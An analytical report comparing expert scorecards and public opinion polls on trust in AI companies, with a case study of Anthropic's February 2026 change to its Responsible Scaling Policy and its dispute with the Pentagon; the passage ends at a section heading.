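*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies, including Apple, which signed the commitments in July 2024. Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only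 evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

OpenAI came first, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and the average company met about half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score for this commitment is 17 percent in the abstract but 22.9 percent in the results section. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most 66.7 percent, so the average cannot exceed 20.8 percent.

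These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many because they produce neither.

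The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven reviewers then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

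The table shows the results for every company in the Index and for five others that signed the White House commitments. The Index's numerical scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | White House commitments, 2024 | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | – | 0.88 (D−) |
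| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | – | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | – |
| Amazon | 66.7% | – |
| IBM | 53.3% | – |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | – |
| Apple | 13.3% | – |

The four companies on both scorecards rank in almost the same order, with OpenAI and Anthropic swapping first place. The scorecards confirm each other less than this suggests, because both teams relied mostly on what the companies had published about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

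The Index's criteria are also open to objection. A company gets credit under one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and under another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral, which came last, did not answer the survey. The company, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

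The Index's reviewers also criticized Anthropic, which ranked first. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold, and argued that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". No company earned more than a D+ for existential safety. A legislator who relied on these experts would conclude that Anthropic's commitments are better than its competitors' but still not good enough.

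Most surveys that ask AI researchers directly about their trust in companies are dated. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey, conducted three years before ChatGPT, of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to shape AI in the public interest, and low trust in Facebook and in Chinese companies. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the public how confident they were that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. More than half of each group had little or no confidence.

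### What the public thinks

Reuters and the market research company Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Thirty-nine percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, 11 percent thought the effect was positive, and half were unsure or did not answer. So many people who worried about the companies were undecided about the technology. Sixty-nine percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which shows that developers' own statements do reach the public.

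The Reuters/Ipsos question covers the whole industry, but someone who thinks AI companies do too little may still trust one of them. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey that asked about companies by name. The polling company co/efficient questioned 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline in May 2026. When asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 percent chose none or were unsure, and Google led the companies with 10 percent.

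The two companies behind this survey are Veleonis, which advises leaders on politics and public opinion, and co/efficient, which sells polling and messaging. They name no other sponsor. In the release, they argue that the AI industry has neglected public trust, a problem that clients might pay them to solve. This commercial interest may have influenced which figures they put in the headline, but it is no reason to dismiss the figures.

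An endorsement should move a voter who answered "unsure" much more than one who answered "none". The 59 percent combines both answers, so it doesn't show how many of these voters researchers could win over. Asking which company a voter trusts *most* also hides some trust, since someone who trusts Google and Microsoft equally can name only one.

About 54 percent of the same voters named Google as the company they trusted most for online search, more than five times as many as named it for responsible AI. They viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably by an average of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably by 20 to 42 points. People can therefore trust a company's products without trusting its work on AI.

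Apple is the clearest case of experts and the public differing. Voters like it, and Sherwood News (2026) reports that it earned a "very good" score in a national reputation poll, yet it came last of the 16 companies that experts scored on the White House commitments. The two audiences were judging different things, since the experts looked only at safety documents, which most of Apple's customers have presumably never looked for.

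In Britain, people who use AI think better of AI companies than other people do. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 percent of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, rising to 76 percent among people who never use AI. Daily users were the only group in which favourable opinions (41 percent) outnumbered unfavourable ones (34 percent). Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies that make it, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

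Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to make people less cautious about it. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72 percent of Americans, and 78 percent of the most frequent users, supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. If American users resemble British ones, many people like the companies but still want AI development slowed.

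Repeated polls show trust falling. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent in a year, and from 30 to 20 percent among adults under 30. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) cites a Pew finding that more than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. These questions don't name any company, so the results cannot show whether trust in a particular developer has fallen too.

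### Reputation, party and who gives the rating

The Axios Harris Poll, which ranks 100 prominent companies by reputation, hints that politicians' opinions influence voters'. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios (2026) suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans.

Anthropic doesn't fit this explanation well. Republicans and Democrats rated it within 1 point of each other, even though it had infuriated the Trump administration earlier in the year. The poll included Anthropic for the first time (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to help show whether it would have had a Republican lead like OpenAI's without the dispute. Democrats may also have become more sceptical of OpenAI for reasons unrelated to Trump.

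Anthropic ranked 15th in this poll and OpenAI 68th. That is hard to reconcile with the May survey, in which voters viewed both companies unfavourably. The results may differ because different people gave the ratings. Harris started by asking 6,226 Americans which companies came to mind (Axios, 2026). If most of those who then rated Anthropic were familiar with it, they were probably an unusual group.

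Caliber's *Few People Trust AI* reports that 83 percent of people surveyed had heard of ChatGPT and 21 percent had heard of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Caliber, which sells research on companies' reputations, concludes that smaller AI companies are more trusted and may be building credibility with developers and researchers. But people who know a less famous product have often sought it out, so they may have liked the company from the start. Testing whether fame lowers trust would require tracking trust in the same company as it becomes better known.

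### Why Amodei beats Altman in one poll and loses in another

Voters polled by co/efficient in May gave Dario Amodei of Anthropic a net rating of −33, meaning that unfavourable opinions exceeded favourable ones by 33 points. Sam Altman of OpenAI got −51 and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta got −66. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, at −3.

In August the business news channel CNBC and Generation Lab, which researches young people's opinions, published a survey of Americans aged 18 to 34. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* gives the sample as 1,088. About 76 percent did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the figure for Altman at 69 percent. Amodei, who came second of the four executives among voters, came last of the same four among young adults.

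The measured gap of 7 points between the two men is unlikely to be due to chance. In a random sample of 1,088 people, the measured gap would be within 4.4 points of the true gap at least 95 percent of the time.

Name recognition could explain much of it. In January, Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a poll in which 44 percent of respondents had no opinion of Altman and 18 percent had no opinion of Zuckerberg. Amodei is probably less well known than Altman. People without an opinion pull a net rating towards zero because they count as neither favourable nor unfavourable.

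If 80 percent of voters have an opinion of Altman and 82 percent of those dislike him, his net rating is about −51. If only 52 percent have an opinion of Amodei and 82 percent of those dislike him, his net rating is about −33. These percentages are invented, but the ratio of 52 to 80 is not. If about 65 percent as many voters had an opinion of Amodei as of Altman, Amodei's advantage would disappear among voters who have an opinion.

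The young adults surveyed apparently could not answer "don't know". TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 31 percent trusted Altman and 24 percent trusted Amodei, and for each man the shares who trusted and distrusted him add up to 100 percent. Someone who had never heard of Amodei still had to choose, and most people would not say that they trust a stranger with a powerful technology. Suppose that 80 percent know Altman and 52 percent know Amodei. If 36 percent of those who know each man trust him, and 10 percent of those who don't know him say they do, the survey would show the actual results of 31 and 24 percent, even though people who know the two men trust them equally.

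This explanation doesn't easily account for Nadella. He is surely less famous than Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, yet young adults trusted him most, at 35 percent. Perhaps they know Microsoft and judged him by it. Amodei would benefit less from his association with Anthropic if few of them had heard of the company.

The two surveys also asked different questions. Voters gave a general opinion of each executive, while the young adults said whether they trusted him to act responsibly on AI. A voter could dislike Altman and still expect him to be careful, or like Amodei and think that nobody in his position will be. Age may matter as well. Young adults may know OpenAI from using ChatGPT, and Gallup found that their trust in businesses that use AI has fallen faster than other people's. But a general fall in trust would lower both men's ratings without necessarily reversing their order. Testing the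 effect of age would require asking young and old people the same question in the same month.

Polls about the same person can differ by more than this. In Tech Oversight's January poll, 26 percent had a favourable opinion of Altman and 30 percent an unfavourable one, for a net rating of −4. Four months later, his net rating in co/efficient's poll was −51. People without an opinion can't account for the difference, because leaving them out of the January poll only lowers his rating to −7. Public opinion may have turned against him, but the two polls also questioned different people in different ways, so their ratings aren't directly comparable.

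On 13 November 2026 YouGov, which sells market research and brand tracking, asked Americans a broader question about the leaders of "major AI companies" as a group. *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) avoids using unfamiliar names, but it can't show whether people trust Amodei and Altman differently, and one respondent may be thinking of Musk and another of Nadella.

### A rank correlation between experts and young adults

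Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The CNBC survey includes the chief executives of five companies in the AI Safety Index. The table ranks each company by its expert score and by how few young adults distrust its chief executive, and *d* is the difference between the two ranks.

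| Company | Expert score | Expert rank | Distrust of chief executive | Public rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 76% (Amodei) | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 69% (Altman) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2.01 | 3 | 74% (Pichai) | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 71% (Zuckerberg) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 70% (Musk) | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 28. For *n* companies, the correlation is

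1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 28) / (5 × 24) = −0.4.

Taken at face value, the results show that young adults tend to distrust the leaders of the companies that experts rate highest, but five companies are too few to prove much. Of the 120 ways to rank five companies, 62 would give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. Even a correlation of 0.9 would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level with so few companies, and a correlation of 0.4 would need about 25 companies to be significant.

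The correlation is also sensitive to small changes. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are within two points of each other, and counting them as tied changes it to −0.67. Replacing the young adults with co/efficient's voters leaves three companies with published ratings for their chief executives: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The voters rank these three in the same order as the experts, for a correlation of 1, but two random rankings of three companies would match one time in six. So the public can appear to agree or disagree with the same expert scorecard, depending on the poll.

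Using a chief executive to stand for a company creates another problem. Musk also runs carmaking and space businesses and has a long political record. Sundar Pichai runs all of Google, while the Index grades Google DeepMind. A pollster could avoid this problem by asking directly about companies' safety promises.

### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

Amodei responded to this mood in a social media post in August 2026, reported by Common Dreams (2026). He wrote that the public had a negative view of AI and called this "fundamentally a crisis of trust". In his view, ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and always suspect them of finding some new way to take advantage. He thought the causes went back decades and AI was only the latest case. He said "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might help, and doubted that any publicity campaign would.

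Polls show that distrust extends well beyond AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans' net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly was −14, slightly better than −18 for large technology companies and −22 for news organisations. In co/efficient's survey, 83 percent distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly.

But the same voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably. Those companies have been part of the technology industry for decades, so distrust of the whole industry doesn't explain why voters saw Anthropic and OpenAI differently. Old suspicions also don't explain the recent fall in Gallup's figures. Amodei has an interest in this diagnosis, because it puts most of the blame on events before his company existed. The Index's reviewers pointed to something more recent, the pledges that companies, including his, had weakened.

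His remedy would strengthen some grounds for trust more than others. A cure for cancer would show that AI companies can do something extraordinary that benefits the public, but not that a company would hold back a dangerous model when a competitor was about to release one. The company could become very popular while people remained unsure whether it would keep its promises.

### Genetically modified food

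Experts can be confident for years while the public remains unconvinced. The Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) compared American adults with members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It found that 88 percent of the scientists but only 37 percent of the public thought genetically modified food was generally safe to eat. Two-thirds of the public thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of such crops.

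That last figure may partly explain why the scientists' confidence didn't carry over, since people have little reason to follow experts they think don't know the answer. An AI company could have the same problem if voters thought that nobody, including researchers, understood what its models might do.

The comparison with AI is limited because AI experts have not endorsed the companies the way scientists endorsed modified food. The Index's reviewers gave no company better than a C+, and in 2024 a majority of experts told Pew they had little or no confidence in the companies. The three-quarters of Americans who worry that AI companies do too little about safety are not rejecting expert opinion, and may have absorbed it or reached a similar view on their own.

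### A survey that could show transfer

These polls and scorecards can show whether audiences agree, but not whether one audience's trust influenced another's. To test for influence, a survey has to measure an audience's trust before and after that audience learns what another one thinks.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same core questions about AI to 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and to 1,320 in June and July, and it reports the answers by party, age and use of AI. A survey of whether trust carries over from one audience to another needs these features, but it should also question the same people each time. If different people answer each time, chance alone can produce a change of up to 3.8 points. If the same 1,300 people answer twice and one in ten changes their answer, that figure falls to about 1.7 points.

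The publication of the AI Safety Index would be a good occasion to test whether experts' judgments of AI developers affect public trust. The index comes out twice a year and covers evidence up to some weeks before publication (3 June for the July 2026 edition). Much of the conduct it judges is therefore already public, and the new information is mostly what the experts think of it. In the July 2026 edition, xAI's grade fell from D to F and Meta's rose from D to D+. A pollster could have asked people in late June, and again in late July, how much they would rely on each company to hold back a dangerous model.

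In the second round, the pollster should tell a random half of the respondents the new grades and who gave them. Waiting for the news to spread would probably not work. If one person in ten heard about the grades and trust in xAI fell by 10 points among them, the national figure would fall by 1 point, too little to detect. The people who heard would also be those who follow AI closely, and other news might have changed their minds. A third round, a few months later, would show whether any effect lasted.

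A new poll could get better answers by borrowing several details from existing ones. It should let respondents answer "don't know" separately from "none". It should first ask which companies they have heard of and include an invented one, as a Caltech survey did, to identify people who claim to know every company. The pollster should put the same questions to AI researchers and legislative staff in the same weeks, and tell a random half of each group what the public thinks. The public's views may also influence these groups, since a legislator who learns that voters distrust a company has a reason to distrust its promises, or at least to say so in public.

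## Anthropic's two decisions of February 2026 and how each audience responded

In one week, Anthropic gave its audiences two strong reasons to revise their opinion of it. On Tuesday 24 February 2026, its new safety policy took effect, dropping the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Two days later, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and by the end of Friday the Trump administration had punished it.

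The first decision disappointed many safety researchers, and the second seems to have pleased many users. If trust carries over between audiences, users should have shared some of the researchers' disappointment, and officials should have shared some of the users' approval. The week provides only observational evidence, because every audience could see both decisions for itself and nobody controlled who heard what.

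### What Anthropic promised before and after

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It set capability thresholds, each requiring a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, the highest level it had worked out in detail, was meant to stop people with basic technical training from getting help with weapons, and to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing model weights.

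If a model needed ASL-3 protection that wasn't ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

A footnote to version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how this exception grew from 2023, when it covered only an extreme emergency,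 such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Matter | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against novices making chemical or biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
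| Adequate safeguards not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause or withdraw, subject to the footnote | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest threshold for automated AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Standards for later levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of goals that are not binding |
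| Reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model is deployed | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The two situations concern only models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until it has done as well as they have. The policy contains no promise to delay if even one serious competitor goes ahead carelessly, which is when a unilateral pause would hurt the company most.

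Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between April and late May 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

### Why the company dropped the pledge

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had written that its highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible".

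These reasons rest on a collective action argument that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and those who paused will be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's rewrite, defended it in a long post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reported that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models crossing the next thresholds within two years. He knew of no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that it amounted to a pause. He also worried that the old policy affected the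 company's judgement, because staff who know that declaring a threshold crossed could stop the company have a reason not to declare it.

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the Pentagon's ultimatum probably didn't prompt it. His account is less useful for judging whether the company acted out of self-interest, because the reasons in it could all be true and a company that only wanted to avoid an expensive pause could still have given the same ones.

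### Researchers who had relied on the pledge

Much of the criticism came from people who thought the new policy was better than the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to drop it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for breaking a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar position on 1 April in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, and argued that people should trust future promises from Anthropic and other developers less as a result.

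The dispute over whether Anthropic had made a promise is the best evidence in this episode of trust passing from one audience to another, because it concerns assurances that Anthropic's own staff gave to outsiders. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalled that employees told him in 2022 not to worry because Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When the company did so, employees pointed to the scaling policy instead. Some outsiders had evidently believed the company partly because they believed its employees.

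When a critic doubted that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, told him he obviously hadn't read it. The 2023 policy did commit the company to pause whenever its ability to build models outpaced its safety procedures. After the change, Hubinger said he had only been describing where the lines were and had never claimed that the company couldn't move them. Habryka replied that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

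Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he was surprised at how few specific examples anyone gave of who had promised what, or of who had made important decisions because of it. A commenter, aysja, had claimed that people chose careers because of the pledge. A survey of safety researchers could show how many did, if any, but a handful of forum posts is too small a sample to establish the number.

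Commenters quickly raised the issue of self-interest. Habryka argued that the impression employees gave had won them social acceptance for working at Anthropic, and that those involved were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Another commenter was astonished that people wrote at such length about the change without mentioning that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when the company went public. Mehta and Winship would expect such suspicions to destroy an actor's ability to persuade. Yet Habryka accepted the company's main argument while distrusting the people who made it, perhaps because he could check the argument himself.

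Others approved. The researcher known as davidad thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as steps towards an international agreement. He thought such an agreement was no longer plausible and that Anthropic was now "doing good". Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but grew more positive as they studied the details. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a pledge that it would ignore. They also valued the new risk reports, although Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told TIME that the company was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up.

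Researchers therefore did not all react the same way. How far their trust fell depended on what they had believed beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long been pessimistic about AI, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever given the policy any credence.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Until recently, Claude had been the only model of its kind approved for classified military systems. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes under a contract worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Duffy recounts in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that, more than a week before the deadline, a senior defence official told Axios the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing its hand.

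Both sides argued from principle. The Pentagon held that no supplier may insert itself into the chain of command by restricting the lawful use of a critical tool. Amodei answered that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. He also argued that current AI was too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was contrary to American values.

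On Thursday 26 February Amodei rejected the Pentagon's final offer, and the department's top research official called him a liar with a God complex. On Friday President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

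Hours later, OpenAI announced that its models would replace Claude on the classified network. Sam Altman, who had earlier supported Anthropic's position, said the agreement contained the same protections and that the Pentagon already reflected them in law and policy. OpenAI named three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also kept control over what system it built. Duffy points out that if the government broke the terms, OpenAI could enforce them only by ending the contract, which Anthropic had also thought it was free to do.

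If OpenAI's limits were as similar to Anthropic's as Altman said, the Pentagon's reason for accepting them is unclear. It may have been able to agree to limits it regarded as existing law but not to limits that a company imposed on it. Or OpenAI's limits may have been weaker in practice. The following Monday, Altman announced changes to strengthen the protection against surveillance and admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

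The Pentagon made the designation official on 5 March, and Amodei said the company would challenge it in court. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that federal codes define such a risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. Duffy thought the most likely legal basis was Section 3252, a procurement statute that the Pentagon can use only when less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available and that it had never publicly used against any company. The alternative, a 2018 law, would have required 30 days' notice and allowed review by a federal appeals court. Neither law authorised Hegseth's wider demand that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and Amodei said the formal notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

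A court that hears such a challenge decides whether the government followed the law, so a ruling for or against Anthropic would not show whether the judge believed its safety commitments.

### How many users came

On Saturday 28 February, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* cites a finding by the market research firm Sensor Tower that by Monday Claude led on American phones of all kinds, the first time its downloads had outpaced ChatGPT's. On Google's own chart, however, Claude was fourth or fifth on Monday, depending on the report.

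Anthropic reported record sign-ups in the last week of February and more than a million a day in the first week of March. Claude became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. One-star reviews of ChatGPT there rose by 775 percent on the Saturday.

These numbers measure a burst of activity against a small base. Gold reports in *Anthropic's Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud* that the web analytics company Similarweb estimated that Claude's app usually had fewer than 2 million daily users and ChatGPT's more than 20 million. A million sign-ups a day for a week would bring Claude 7 million accounts, equal to less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The growth in one-star reviews is even harder to interpret without the number of reviews on an ordinary day.

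Downloading a free app also takes little trust, since a new user risks only a few minutes and some private data.

### Why they came

Claude was already becoming more popular before the quarrel peaked. It ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February, which mocked OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT. It stayed in the top 10 after that, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By 2 March, active free users had increased by more than 60 percent since the start of the year, and daily sign-ups had quadrupled. The advertisements, or the product launches around the same time, can explain how Claude reached the top 10. They are a poor explanation for its later growth, because Similarweb found that daily downloads doubled in the last week of February, well after the game.

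New features may have helped a little. On the Friday of the designation, Anthropic introduced a simpler way to import a user's history from other chatbots. This made it easier to leave ChatGPT but gave people who were content with it little reason to switch. Anthropic didn't extend Claude's memory of past conversations to free users until the Monday, after Claude had already reached first place.

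Hostility to OpenAI is a more serious rival explanation. Users posted guides to deleting their ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude. A Reddit post urging people to cancel received 30,000 upvotes, and an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Some of these critics cited a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made to a group supporting Trump, which was unrelated to Anthropic's conduct. But if people had only wanted to leave OpenAI, Google's Gemini should have gained too, yet it was fourth in Apple's store that weekend. These protesters seem to have preferred the company that had refused the deal.

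Dislike of the administration probably also mattered, since Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Claude's success in other countries doesn't rule this out, because many people abroad dislike Trump. However, Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic nearly equally in the later Axios Harris poll, which is some evidence against a strong partisan effect.

Publicity is the simplest explanation, but it explains why people had opinions of the two companies that weekend better than it explains why those opinions differed. Gold notes that most people had probably not heard of Anthropic a month earlier, and that Google searches for its name reached their highest level since the company was founded. Someone who downloads an app because it is in the news hasn't necessarily taken a side. However, ChatGPT was in the same news, and its ratings collapsed.

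A comparison of the two companies also fits the theory of costly commitments. Both said they opposed the same uses of their technology, but Anthropic lost a contract by insisting on its limits and OpenAI won one while claiming much the same limits. Suppose a user starts with a 0.5 probability that each company is sincere. If a sincere company would give up the contract with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.1, her trust in Anthropic rises to 0.86. If both kinds of company would sign a contract with agreeable limits, OpenAI's announcement leaves her trust in it at 0.5. Trust in OpenAI fell, however, which the calculation can explain only if users thought an insincere company was more likely to step in so soon after its rival's punishment.

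### Whether the rise lasted

More than a million people a day were still signing up for Claude on 5 March, so the rise continued past the weekend. Sign-up figures don't show whether those people came back. Similarweb's figures for the first days showed no comparable jump in use, although use would lag behind downloads. Claude's website still had about 3 million weekly visitors, compared with more than 30 million for ChatGPT.

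In co/efficient's May poll, American voters viewed Anthropic unfavourably on balance. This is consistent with the rise in downloads, because a million enthusiasts can push an app up the charts while most voters dislike the company or barely know it. Downloads don't measure the opinions of people who decide never to try Claude, so they would have risen even if Anthropic had lost as many admirers as it gained in the quarrel.

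### Officials, legislators and contractors

Users' enthusiasm did not visibly soften the executive branch's position. The Pentagon formalised the designation after five days of headlines about Claude's popularity. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic, reposted a comment that called the company's troubles a "Hype Tax". Amodei reported productive talks with the Pentagon in the days before the designation, but they concerned continued use or a smooth handover, and he didn't attribute them to public support.

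Legislators were more sympathetic, though mostly for their own reasons. As the deadline approached, the four senators who led their parties on the Armed Services Committee and on defence appropriations asked the two sides to keep negotiating. After the designation, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, called it a dangerous misuse of a tool meant for technology that adversaries control. Former defence and national security officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, made the same argument in a letter to lawmakers. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought the designation was massive overreach.

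All of these people could defend Anthropic without trusting its safety commitments. A senator who thought Amodei was a hypocrite could still object to the government treating an American company like a foreign saboteur. The former officials came closest to vouching for the company, since their letter contrasted firms beholden to Beijing or Moscow with American innovators who operate openly under the law. But they were vouching for its loyalty and legality, and offered no opinion on whether it could stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

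Business customers' responses depended on their exposure to the government. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the President's direction and look to other suppliers, and that it expected little disruption. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the rule allowed the company to keep working with Anthropic outside defence. Neither company said it had changed its mind about Claude. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, Lockheed cooperated with a powerful customer, which doesn't require trust. So contractors following officials in turning away from Anthropic doesn't show that distrust had spread.

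### Staff

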